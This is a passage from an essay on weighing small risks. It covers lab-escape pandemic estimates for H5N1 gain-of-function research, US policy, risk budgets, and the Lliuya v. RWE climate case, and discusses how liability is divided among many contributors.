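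Suppose the yearly chance of extinction by asteroid is 5 in a billion, and a deflection system would remove nine-tenths of it. Suppose there is also a yearly chance of 0.5 in a billion that somebody would use the system to steer an asteroid into the Earth. Building the system would lower the total yearly chance of extinction by 4 in a billion, but a rule against any chance of causing extinction would forbid it.

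Judging projects by their net risk could be too lenient if it let people buy permission for dangerous ones. A company might run an experiment with a one in a million chance of causing extinction and pay for asteroid defences that reduce the risk by more than that. Together, the two make extinction less likely. But if the company could pay for the defences without running the experiment, the experiment should be compared with that option, and it still adds a one in a million risk. Offsetting should count only when the dangerous act itself reduces the other risk, or when nobody could achieve the reduction without the act.

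The net change in risk also matters in the stranger's case. Paying might stop him from killing everyone, but it might also fund the weapon he claims to have or encourage others to make such threats. Another stranger, just as hard to rule out, might destroy the world if people give in. If paying were exactly as likely to cause such a catastrophe as to prevent one, the chances would cancel out, as they did in Ord and colleagues' example of the dropped pencil.

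But the cancellation has to be very precise. If the chance that the threat is true is 1 in a trillion, the chances on the other side must match it to within about one part in a thousand for Δ to stay below 1 in a quadrillion. Bostrom's mugger insists that his word must count at least a little in his favour. That is plausible, since hardly any other stranger has promised to destroy the world if you pay. On the other hand, a man who threatens to kill everyone for $100 has given you reason to think he would do something terrible with the money. Nobody can say with much confidence which consideration is stronger. That is a fair reason to refuse to pay, but it is a judgement about this stranger's threat and doesn't prove that all very small risks cancel out.

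### Known mechanisms and bare possibilities

One possible test is that a risk counts only if somebody can explain how the harm would happen, as physicists could for the collider but nobody can for a dropped pencil. Courts applied a similar test when they asked for a "coherent account" or for more than a bare logical possibility.

The distinction between a bare possibility and a risk with a mechanism behind it is principled when used to judge the net change in risk. Without a mechanism, there is usually no reason to think that an act is more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it. The possibility then favours neither choice, so it can be ignored without setting a cut-off for small probabilities. A mechanism supported by evidence can show that the act increases the risk on balance, and by roughly how much. If good evidence shows a net increase of 1 in a trillion in the chance of extinction,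 its small size alone is no reason to ignore it.

A story about how something might happen is not evidence that it will. Each detail the stranger adds about his virus makes his story less likely to be true, even if it sounds more convincing. The lack of a known mechanism doesn't establish safety either, as the unforeseen lithium reaction at Castle Bravo showed. Doing something entirely new can therefore add to the risk even when nobody can say how. By contrast, people know that dropping a pencil is safe because they have done it so often.

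Martin Smith offers a different way to choose which risks to ignore, based on how abnormal an outcome would be, given the evidence. He calls this *normic* risk. Somebody who draws lots to decide whether to kill an innocent person can't ignore the risk of death, however many blank tickets there are, because drawing the marked ticket would be just as normal as drawing any other. A fatal accident on a short drive would be more abnormal, because something would have to go wrong first, such as the brakes failing. This explains why we might refuse to hold the lottery but still make the drive, even if the drive were more likely to kill somebody. Smith says his theory also lets us keep the wallet.

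An event can be abnormal even if its mechanism is familiar. Brake failure and an explosion at a well-run chemical plant both have familiar mechanisms, but each requires something to go wrong. If the limit on normic risk were loose enough to permit the drive, it might also permit engineers to ignore the explosion, which is the kind of accident safety regulators want them to consider. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the theory still violates dominance, because it can treat two paints as equally good when one carries an abnormal risk of cancer. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers their objections and suggests ways to modify the theory.

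## Laboratories working with dangerous viruses: how small risks from many actors add up

A pandemic that began in a well-run virus laboratory would be abnormal in Martin Smith's sense, since several safeguards would have to fail first. But if enough laboratories do dangerous work for enough years, such a pandemic may still be likely. Its probability depends on the risk from each laboratory, and published estimates of that risk differ by a factor of about 40 million.

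The dispute is about H5N1, a strain of bird flu. By 2012 it had killed about 60 per cent of the people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever spread from one person to another. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The teams wanted to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, but critics feared that one of the new strains might start one.

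### Two estimates of the risk from one laboratory

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported most research on deadly organisms but called for a halt to experiments of this kind. Marc Lipsitch is an epidemiologist and Thomas Inglesby a biosecurity specialist. They used American government records from 2004 to 2010, which included four infections among workers in high-containment laboratories. The records covered 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year), so the rate of infection was about 0.2 per cent. They put the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at 5 to 60 per cent. The chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year is then between

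0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 ≈ 0.001,

or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. If a pandemic infects 24 to 38 per cent of seven billion people and kills 1 to 60 per cent of those it infects, between roughly 20 million and 1.6 billion people die. In their *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015), they give the expected toll as 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. The older upper figure of 1.4 million is still in circulation, for example in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis.

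In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) objected that these figures did not reflect the precautions in his own laboratory. The table shows his adjustments.

| Fouchier's reason | Factor by which it lowers the risk |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he counts fewer than one instead of four | 4 |
| Ten people have access to his laboratory, against an average of about 34 | 3.4 |
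| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | about 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| The altered viruses spread less easily than pandemic flu | 2 |

Together these reduce the risk by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier concluded that a worker in his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it to at least one other person less than once in 33 billion years. People sometimes misquote this figure as the expected wait for a pandemic.

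### Which assumptions make the difference

Three of the factors, one of 10 and two of 100, together reduce the estimate 100,000-fold. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well the individual safety measures work, and he chose 10 as a cautious guess. In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby call such numbers arbitrary. They think vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if somebody noticed the infection early and the drugs worked against the altered virus.

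The lack of viral infections in the records is also weak evidence. As with the people who tried a new food without falling ill, no cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 per cent, which is only slightly below the 0.2 per cent that Lipsitch and Inglesby started from. Many of the workers in the records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier partly counts those protections twice. His precautions also can't protect people elsewhere if material leaves containment, as happened in three incidents at American government laboratories where staff wrongly believed that dangerous material was harmless and took it out.

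The largest problem is that Fouchier multiplies the factors as if the safeguards fail independently, but drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the accident. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, cite a simulation in which 5 to 15 per cent of escapes went undetected. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together can lower the risk by at most a factor of 10, however well they work on the other nine, whereas Fouchier assumes a factor of 500.

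These objections refute the figure of 33 billion years, but they don't establish the higher estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average over many kinds of laboratory, and a very careful one could easily be ten times safer. Nobody knows whether a virus that spreads between ferrets would also spread between people. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that this doubt reduces the benefits of the research as well as the risk. If only a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous to people, the risk would be a quarter as large, but health officials who used the results to pick out threatening natural strains would be misled three times out of four.

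The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions. If we extend the British line for industrial sites to an accident that kills 20 million people, the highest acceptable probability is 1 in 2 billion a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is 200,000 times that, while Fouchier's is well below it. With the same toll and a value of $13 million per life, the expected deaths from one laboratory-year would cost $26 billion on Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate and about $8,000 on Fouchier's.

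Ord and colleagues' formula offers a way to use an argument like Fouchier's. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is badly wrong, and that the true risk is 1 in 10,000 if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a million per laboratory-year, or 20 expected deaths. That is 100 times lower than the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby, but more than 30,000 times higher than Fouchier's.

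A separate and much more detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in all American research of this type at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Even the lower end of that range would match Fouchier's figure only if the United States had more than 600,000 such laboratories.

### What American policy forbids

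In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The policy covers research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven results, such as helping an organism spread. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of such work. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a critic of the research, interprets the policy as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

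In this policy, "substantial risk" refers to the chance that an experiment produces a more dangerous organism. The policy sets no minimum for the chance that the organism escapes, so a laboratory can't obtain an exemption by pointing to its safeguards. Officials therefore don't have to decide whether Fouchier or Lipsitch is right about accidents. The policy contains no numerical threshold. Its definition of "has the potential" excludes results that experts consider technically possible but "highly unlikely", and it states no exception for deadlier organisms.

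An independent panel will review borderline projects one at a time. Federal agencies have until November to issue guidance, and potentially dangerous projects remain suspended until the agencies have issued it and set up the review. About 40 projects have been on hold since 2025, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Roughly half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, told reporters that the policy might be too lax or too strict. Officials are also revising general laboratory safety rules, and NIH is accepting responses to its *Request for Comment* (2026) until 19 October.

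The government did not ban privately funded work, though institutions that receive federal money must report it. Other countries can also keep funding the research. Even a well-run review of each American project would therefore not establish how much risk all the laboratories create together, and the policy sets no limit on that total.

### Adding up the laboratories

If one laboratory-year has a probability p of starting a pandemic, it passes safely with probability 1 − p. If n laboratory-years are independent, they all pass safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one pandemic is therefore

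1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This is close to np when it is small. Klotz and Sylvester had earlier used the same formula for escapes. Assuming 42 laboratories, each with a 0.3 per cent chance of an escape per year, they found an 80 per cent chance of at least one escape in 13 years. Most escapes would not start a pandemic, so the table applies the formula to the estimates for pandemics. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* gives a smaller count of 14 laboratories working, as of 2017, on bird flu altered to spread between mammals.

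| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 14 laboratories over ten years | 42 laboratories over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13 per cent | 34 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 1 in 33 billion (Fouchier) | about 1 in 240 million | about 1 in 80 million |

Klotz and Sylvester's best-known figure is a worst-case 27 per cent chance of a pandemic from ten laboratories over ten years. They assumed a 2.4 per cent yearly chance of an escape from each laboratory, which makes at least one escape 91 per cent likely, and then multiplied by a 30 per cent chance that an escape leads to a pandemic. But these assumptions imply an average of 2.4 escapes, each of which could start a pandemic. The chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year is 0.024 × 0.3 = 0.0072, and the formula gives about 51 per cent over 100 laboratory-years.

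But the 2.4 per cent figure is a poor guide to influenza, because it comes from a risk assessment for a planned laboratory in Kansas and concerns foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock. Officials first put the chance of an infection from a release at about 70 per cent over 50 years, and later lowered it to 0.11 per cent. A National Research Council committee rejected the new figure as too optimistic, partly because of how the officials had treated failures that depend on each other.

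If laboratories share a cause of failure, the chance of at least one pandemic is lower than if they fail independently with the same average risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that all 42 laboratories rely on the same faulty safeguard. If they do, each laboratory-year has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a pandemic, and if they don't, there is no risk. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years falls from 34 per cent to about 10 per cent. The expected number of pandemics doesn't change, because the accidents are bunched together, with about four pandemics if the safeguard is faulty and none if it isn't.

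For a given average risk, a cause of failure shared between laboratories lowers the chance of at least one disaster. That would be an improvement if the disaster were extinction, which can happen only once. But this is no reason to welcome shared flaws, because a flaw nobody has noticed usually means the estimate of p was too low.

### Parfit's nuclear engineer

In a chapter on mistakes in moral arithmetic in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit allows that it may be irrational to think about a one in a million chance of killing one person. But he says a nuclear engineer would not be irrational to think about the same chance of killing a million people. Parfit relies here on the size of the harm, as defenders of a sliding scale do.

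His other argument is about repetition. Suppose engineers ignore any chance of one in a million or less, and each component in a reactor has a one in a million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 components in each (the numbers are invented), engineers run this risk 100,000 times a day. In ten days they run it a million times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent. Parfit concludes that a tiny chance matters when it could affect very many people or when people will take it very many times, because the large number roughly cancels out the small one.

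A probability cut-off for single acts therefore doesn't limit the total risk, and it is easy to evade by dividing an activity into smaller acts. If a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of starting a pandemic and operates for 2,000 hours a year, the chance per hour is 1 in 2 million. A regulator who ignored every risk below 1 in a million would have to object to the year's work but could approve each hour of it. This resembles the case of Martin Smith's painter, who could dismiss the risk from asbestos by dividing up the possible outcomes, except that the laboratory divides up its own conduct.

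The crudest way to evade regulation is to divide the work so that each part's risk looks small. A regulator can stop this by assessing whole projects or laboratories, but that doesn't help when different people take the risks. Each of the 42 laboratories might truthfully report a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year without having divided anything, and together they would still have a 4 per cent chance of starting one in ten years.

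### How far other people's risks excuse one's own

Somebody who joins a dangerous field might argue that the world is already in danger and that one more experiment makes little difference. Suppose that others already impose a risk Q of human extinction and that a new experiment has an independent chance p of causing it. The total becomes

1 − (1 − Q)(1 − p) = Q + p(1 − Q).

If an experiment has probability p of causing extinction and the other experiments together have probability Q, it adds p(1 − Q) to the total risk, because it makes a difference only if the others don't cause extinction anyway. If Q is 20 per cent and p is 1 per cent, it adds 0.8 percentage points. The excuse that others might cause extinction anyway therefore removes only a fifth of the blame, even when the risk they impose is enormous. Under the Hand formula, a Q of 20 per cent raises the probability at which an experiment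 worth $1 billion becomes reckless only from 1 in 107 million to about 1 in 86 million.

Even this understates the newcomer's expected harm, because if the others would have caused extinction twenty years later, the newcomer's experiment still deprives everyone of those twenty years. The reduction for harm that others would have caused anyway largely disappears when a disaster can happen again. A second pandemic kills people whether or not there has been a first, so another laboratory adds nearly all of its own expected deaths to the total.

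The excuse becomes strong only when Q is very high, and then it leaves most of the risk unaccounted for. If two experimenters each run an independent 90 per cent risk of causing extinction, the total risk is 99 per cent. Each can say that the other had already made extinction 90 per cent likely, so their own experiment added only 9 percentage points. Together they admit to 18 points, which leaves 81. Those 81 points are the probability that both experiments would be fatal, in which case neither made a difference by itself.

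Parfit gives a simpler example of the same difficulty, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made the outcome worse, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. By this reasoning, both experimenters are answerable for the 99 per cent. The reasoning fits the 42 laboratories less well, because at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year, the amounts that each laboratory adds sum to about 28 of the 34 percentage points. Judging each laboratory by what it adds therefore misses fairly little of the total risk.

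### If someone else would do it instead

A better excuse is that refusing would only let somebody else take one's place. Suppose that if one scientist declines an experiment, there is a probability r that another will do it instead, with a risk p′. The scientist's participation then changes the total risk by

(p − rp′)(1 − Q).

If a replacement is certain and equally careful, taking part does not change the total risk. If the replacement is more careless, taking part lowers it. For example, the total risk falls by about half a percentage point when p is 1 per cent, p′ is 2 per cent, r is 80 per cent and Q is 20 per cent.

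This reasoning is valid, but it is easy to abuse. Only people who would act because the scientist declines count towards r. A rival who will run a similar experiment anyway counts towards Q, which provides only a weak excuse. If two scientists apply for a single grant, one can replace the other, but two laboratories with their own money usually aren't replacements for each other. Scientists who want to do an experiment also have a motive to overestimate r, and they can seldom check it.

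If ten laboratories each continue because another would take over if it stopped, each may be right about that, but nobody would replace them if all ten stopped together. The excuse is therefore no reason to reject an agreement among all ten to stop. It also doesn't free a laboratory from ordinary blame, just as a hired killer is guilty of murder even if the client had a second killer waiting.

Replacement matters to governments too, as the American policy shows. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that a quarter of the relevant research is American. If the United States stopped its share and nobody replaced it, the worldwide risk would fall by about a quarter. If all of the work moved to equally safe laboratories abroad, the risk would not change, and if it moved to laboratories twice as dangerous, the risk would rise by a quarter. The American government encourages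 other countries to stop, but it can't require them to.

### A budget for the total

Small risks that add up are less of a problem if people weigh each act by its expected harm, however small the probability. If the benefits of each laboratory-year outweigh the deaths it is expected to cause, the same is true of all of them together, as long as the benefits also add up. In research they often don't, because the first laboratory to identify a dangerous mutation may help people prepare for it, but the 42nd to study the same question adds much less knowledge and the same risk.

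Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, apply the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics. It permits an experiment that endangers lives only if the humanitarian benefits are large enough and no safer method could achieve them. As in Aubrey's case, only the extra benefit of the dangerous option counts.

Judging the whole group accounts for both the total risk and the overlap in benefits. But a verdict that 42 laboratories are jointly reckless doesn't settle what any one of them should do. It also applies equally to the safest laboratory and the most careless one.

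A risk budget turns the judgement about the group into limits for its members. Somebody sets a ceiling R on the total risk over a period and divides it among those who carry on the activity. If n laboratory-years receive equal shares, each may have a risk of

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n) ≈ R/n.

If 42 laboratories equally share a ceiling of 1 per cent on their total risk over ten years, each can run a risk of about 1 in 42,000 a year. If laboratories can't get their annual risk below 1 in 10,000, the ceiling allows only about ten of them, and at 1 in 1,000 it allows only one. If Fouchier is right about his laboratory, the ceiling would not constrain anyone who adopted his precautions.

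Laboratories can't set such a budget themselves, because each would have to know what all the others were doing and would benefit from a low estimate of its own risk. The new American review panel could keep a running total for the projects it approves, though the policy doesn't require it to. A national ceiling would still let other countries take as much risk as they liked, and everyone would be exposed to the result. Klotz and Sylvester proposed an international agreement, with inspectors who could visit laboratories on short notice. Something like that seems necessary, because a government that can't check whether others are keeping to their shares has little reason to keep to its own.

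Choosing the ceiling requires a judgement about the benefits of the whole field. Fouchier suggests comparing the risk with that of a natural pandemic instead. Influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, a chance of about 3 per cent a year, and he argues that the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates imply that 42 laboratories would add between 0.4 and 4 per cent a year, so his claim depends on his own figure for accidents. Even if he is right, people who impose a risk can't justify it by pointing to a larger natural one, which is the reason Kent gave for rejecting the asteroid test.

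A budget also needs a rule for new laboratories. If 42 more open and each receives the original share, the total doubles to about 2 per cent. Keeping the ceiling means halving everyone's share to 1 in 84,000, which may force laboratories that met the old limit to rebuild or close. The authority could hold some shares in reserve, or make new laboratories buy shares from existing ones, but selling to the highest bidder would favour rich institutions over useful research. Equal shares for each laboratory would also reward anyone who split one laboratory into two, so the authority would have to divide the budget according to the work done.

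A new laboratory is still bound by the ceiling when existing laboratories already exceed it, though newcomers sometimes argue otherwise. If the existing laboratories have a probability Q of causing a disaster, a new one with its own independent probability p raises the total by p(1 − Q). Unless Q is large, this is almost as much as the newcomer would add if the others posed no risk. Who should pay after a disaster is a separate question of liability.

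A budget for extinction risk can fail even if everyone obeys it, if the authority renews it at the same level forever. Under a ceiling of 1 per cent per decade, the chance that humanity has destroyed itself reaches about one half after 700 years. To keep the total low over a long future, the authority has to set each period's ceiling lower than the last. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves the ceiling every ten years, the total never exceeds 2 per cent, but people must then make the activity twice as safe every decade or do half as much of it.

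## A Peruvian farmer against a German power company: dividing one risk among many contributors

Somebody has to set a risk budget before people start to use it up, but nobody set one for the carbon dioxide that companies released in the twentieth century. In 2015 a Peruvian farmer asked a German court to make one of those companies pay its share of the cost of guarding against the resulting danger. In *Lliuya v. RWE*, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), a regional appeal court, accepted that a company can be liable even if it contributed less than 1 per cent of a danger, but rejected the farmer's claim because it thought the danger too improbable.

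### The claim against RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in the city of Huaraz, about 25 kilometres from the glacial lake Palcacocha. In 1941 the lake broke through its natural dam, and the flood destroyed large parts of the city and killed several thousand people. The glacier above the lake is melting. By February 2016 the lake held 17.4 million cubic metres of water, about two and a half times what Lliuya considered safe.

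RWE controls companies that have burned huge amounts of coal for power. Lliuya first put RWE's share of global emissions at 0.47 per cent, and his lawyer later reduced it to 0.38 per cent, according to CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*. He wanted RWE to pay the same share of the cost of flood protection, roughly €17,000 according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

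The farmer sued under section 1004 of the German Civil Code, not for damages. That section lets an owner demand that anyone who interferes with the property, or is about to, put a stop to it. An owner who removes the interference himself can recover the cost, and he need not show that the other side was at fault or broke a law. RWE had permits and had complied with the emissions trading rules, but the judges held that a permit does not oblige other people to put up with an imminent threat to their property. The case therefore depended on how large the danger was and how much of it came from RWE, not on whether generating power from coal was reasonable.

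### Whether 0.38 per cent is too little

A lower court in Essen had dismissed the claim in 2016 because the flood danger would exist even if RWE had never emitted anything. The Hamm judges asked instead whether the danger would be smaller without RWE's emissions. Lliuya argued that it would be slightly smaller, and the judges held that such a difference was enough to make the emissions a cause.

In German law a cause must also raise the risk substantially. The judges compared RWE with other emitters rather than with the world total. In the ranking Lliuya relied on, RWE was 23rd of the 81 largest emitters. Each had produced less than 3.6 per cent of the total, and RWE's share was about a tenth of the largest.

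RWE had warned that if it was liable, every motorist would be too. The presiding judge called this plainly wrong in law and suited only to frightening the public, according to *Das Ende der Verantwortungslosigkeit* (Klein and Peters, 2025), an analysis published by the campaign group that supported Lliuya. A motorist's contribution isn't substantial. *Success Without Victory* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) interprets the ruling as covering only emitters far above the average.

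Comparing emitters with one another keeps the number of lawsuits manageable, but it makes liability depend on how many owners the power stations have. If 100 unconnected companies had each run a hundredth of RWE's business, each would have produced 0.0038 per cent of the emissions, about a thousandth of the largest emitter's share. A court would probably find none of them liable, although the lake would be just as full. The easiest way to divide emissions like this would be through subsidiaries, but the Hamm judges counted the emissions of RWE's subsidiaries as its own, because RWE decides how they produce power.

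The judges did not need any of this reasoning to reject the claim, and they assumed for the sake of argument that Lliuya's account of the facts was right. They never assessed the science that links particular emitters to particular harms, as Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) points out. RWE said in *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) that the attempt to create a precedent had failed. That goes too far, because German courts often follow one another's reasoning, but they are free to disagree with this ruling.

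### One per cent in thirty years

Section 1004 applies to a future harm only if the harm is a serious and concrete threat. The judges took this to mean that the harm must be sufficiently probable and near in time. They also held that the more important the threatened interest is, the less probable the harm needs to be. In this case they would look no more than 30 years ahead, partly because nobody could seriously predict the state of the lake beyond that. Lliuya had proposed the standard that German authorities use to map flood zones, a flood expected once in 100 years, but the judges thought a claim between private parties needed a more definite threat.

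Court-appointed experts put the chance that a flood would reach the house within 30 years at 1 per cent, or about 1 in 3,000 a year. Even then, the water would be at most 20 centimetres deep and would not harm the building's structure, according to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025). The judges considered damage to the house "highly unlikely" and dismissed the claim.

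Lliuya's expert thought the chance was 10 or even 20 per cent, because warming weakens the frozen rock above the lake. His side also proposed multiplying the official estimate by a "climate factor" of between 2 and 4. The judges replied that the result would still be below 5 per cent, which was too low. According to the summary of the case in the Oberlandesgericht Hamm's *Rechtsprechungsübersicht* (2025), the court rejected such factors altogether because a danger must be assessed for the particular place and situation.

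Verfassungsblog finds this unpersuasive because the court's experts projected past ice avalanches into the future and left out rockfalls, although climate scientists expect mountains to become less stable as they warm. If local data were missing, the judges could have had someone collect them. The objection is strong, and it applies beyond glaciers, because a court that accepts only local records will have trouble recognizing a new kind of danger as a concrete threat.

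The judges compared their threshold with the total chance of a flood, not with RWE's part of it, and this approach is useful for any danger with many contributors. A risk budget also starts from the total. If RWE's share of the risk matched its share of emissions, its part was 0.38 per cent of the 1 per cent chance of a flood, or about 1 in 26,000. If the judges had required RWE's own part to exceed 5 per cent, the company could not have been liable even for a flood that was certain to happen, because its part would still have been only 0.38 per cent.

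The required probability should be far lower for extinction than for 20 centimetres of water in a house. The judges' sliding scale suggests this, but they gave no method for calculating how much lower it should be.

German courts accept much smaller probabilities once a harm has happened. The Hamm judges cited a 1955 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice treated a vaccination as the legal cause of a death, although the chance of death had been below 1 in 10,000. It is easier to justify requiring a high probability before a harm happens if victims can claim compensation afterwards. Nobody could claim compensation after extinction, so a court asked to prevent it has much less reason to insist on a probability as high as 5 per cent.

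### Dividing a loss after the event

Courts have more experience of dividing a loss that has already happened. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman with a tumour blamed DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and she couldn't find out which of them had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills. A company might pay the wrong woman in any one case, but over many cases it would pay for roughly as much harm as its pills had caused.

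English judges faced a similar gap in the evidence in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had negligently exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Scientists could not tell whose asbestos had started the disease. The House of Lords held that an employer could be liable for materially increasing the risk. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the Lords limited each employer's payment to its share of the total risk. Within months, Parliament restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma, under which a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of those responsible.

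The results can differ a good deal. Suppose that three companies supplied the asbestos that made a worker ill, and that the loss is $600,000. Company A supplied half the asbestos, and B and C a quarter each, but B's type was three times as dangerous per tonne. To find the shares of the risk, multiply each company's share of the supply by the danger per tonne:

A : B : C = 50 × 1 : 25 × 3 : 25 × 1 = 2 : 3 : 1.

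A therefore created a third of the risk, B half and C a sixth.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Worker receives if C is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Share of the risk | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several | up to $600,000 | up to $600,000 | up to $600,000 | $600,000 |

Under joint and several liability, a company that has paid the worker can recover part of the money from the others. If they divide the cost according to risk, A, B and C pay the amounts in the middle row. If C is bankrupt, A and B cover its share, so A pays $240,000 and B pays $360,000. Under the other two rules, the worker bears the loss of C's share.

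Dividing liability by market share charges B too little because it leaves out how dangerous B's asbestos was. This method works best when the products are identical, as the DES pills were. Carbon dioxide also fits, since a tonne from RWE warms the planet as much as a tonne from anyone else. Virus laboratories and AI developers are more like the asbestos suppliers, because a company with half the customers might create nearly all of the risk or hardly any.

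Even in *Barker*, where the judges described each employer as liable for creating a risk, a worker who had breathed the dust could claim only if he developed the disease. None of these rules makes people pay for a danger that has not yet caused harm, which is what Lliuya wanted RWE to do.

### The "drop in the ocean" defence

Governments have also argued that their share of a global danger is too small to matter. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands for cutting its emissions too slowly. The country produced about half of 1 per cent of the world's emissions, not much more than the share Lliuya attributed to RWE. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the state had to do its part to protect people's lives and homes. It ruled that neither the country's small share nor other countries' emissions excused the state, because every reduction leaves more of the limited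 amount that the world can still safely emit. The judges upheld an order to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

In a non-binding advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, also found that individual contributors to a danger can be responsible even when there are many of them. The judges considered it scientifically possible to work out each state's share of emissions, and held that an injured state may pursue each wrongdoer separately. They also said that many states' acts can together create a risk of significant harm even if any one state's part is hard to identify. An injured state must still prove the link between another state's wrongful conduct and its own loss.

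These courts were right to reject the defence, because a small share of an enormous harm can itself be a large harm. Suppose many laboratories together create a one in a million chance of extinction, or 8,200 expected deaths. A laboratory responsible for 0.38 per cent of that risk accounts for about 31 of those deaths, and the thousands caused by others would not excuse them.

The Dutch case leaves the practical problem of deciding how much each contributor must do. The judges took the figure of 25 per cent from the bottom of a range that climate scientists had proposed for developed countries and that states had repeatedly referred to in their negotiations. No such figures exist for dangerous research, so a court that wanted to order a laboratory to reduce its risk by a fair share would have to invent the figure.

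### Why criminal courts rarely add up separate risks

Suppose 1,000 strangers each take a separate one-in-a-million chance of killing a crowd. Together they create a risk of about 1 in 1,000, but a prosecutor can't normally charge any of them with that larger risk without proving that they had agreed to act together, or that one of them had meant to help or encourage the others. Without that requirement, a person's guilt would depend on how many strangers happened to be doing the same thing, which he might have no way of knowing.

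Proving that one contribution made the difference is also hard. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man had died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Medical experts could not say that he would have survived without the heroin. Prosecutors argued that it was enough for the heroin to have contributed, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused to impose the longer sentence for drug sales that result in death, partly because nobody could say how large a contribution would have to be. A civil court can solve this problem by ordering a contributor to pay a share of the damages, but a criminal court cannot convict someone of a fraction of a manslaughter.

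Other people's conduct can still matter as one of the circumstances a defendant knew about. A lorry driver who knows that a bridge is already carrying as much as it can bear is reckless to drive on to it, although the same lorry would be safe on an empty bridge. The other vehicles make the driver's own act more dangerous. Independent experiments don't combine in this way. When one laboratory starts work on a dangerous virus, it doesn't make an accident at another laboratory more likely, so each can truthfully say that its own risk has stayed small.

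Prosecutors can add up risks when a single organisation takes them all. A corporation that runs 42 laboratories is one defendant, and its managers can hardly claim to know about only one laboratory. When the laboratories belong to different owners, legislators can avoid the difficulty of combining their risks in a prosecution by making it an offence to work without a licence or to exceed the risk the licence allows. A prosecutor then has to prove only what the defendant did, and can leave the total risk to the licensing authority.

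### What can still work when the harm is extinction

Like strict liability, the rules for dividing a loss are useless after extinction. But before any harm occurs, regulators can use the shares those rules assign to decide how much each contributor must cut or pay.

A court can grant an injunction, for example under section 1004, to stop a danger before it causes harm. But it has to wait for somebody to sue, and it rules only on the parties before it. Lliuya's case took nearly ten years. Licences are the natural way to enforce a risk budget, because a licensing authority can require laboratories to show that their work is safe before they begin, and it can consider all the applications together.

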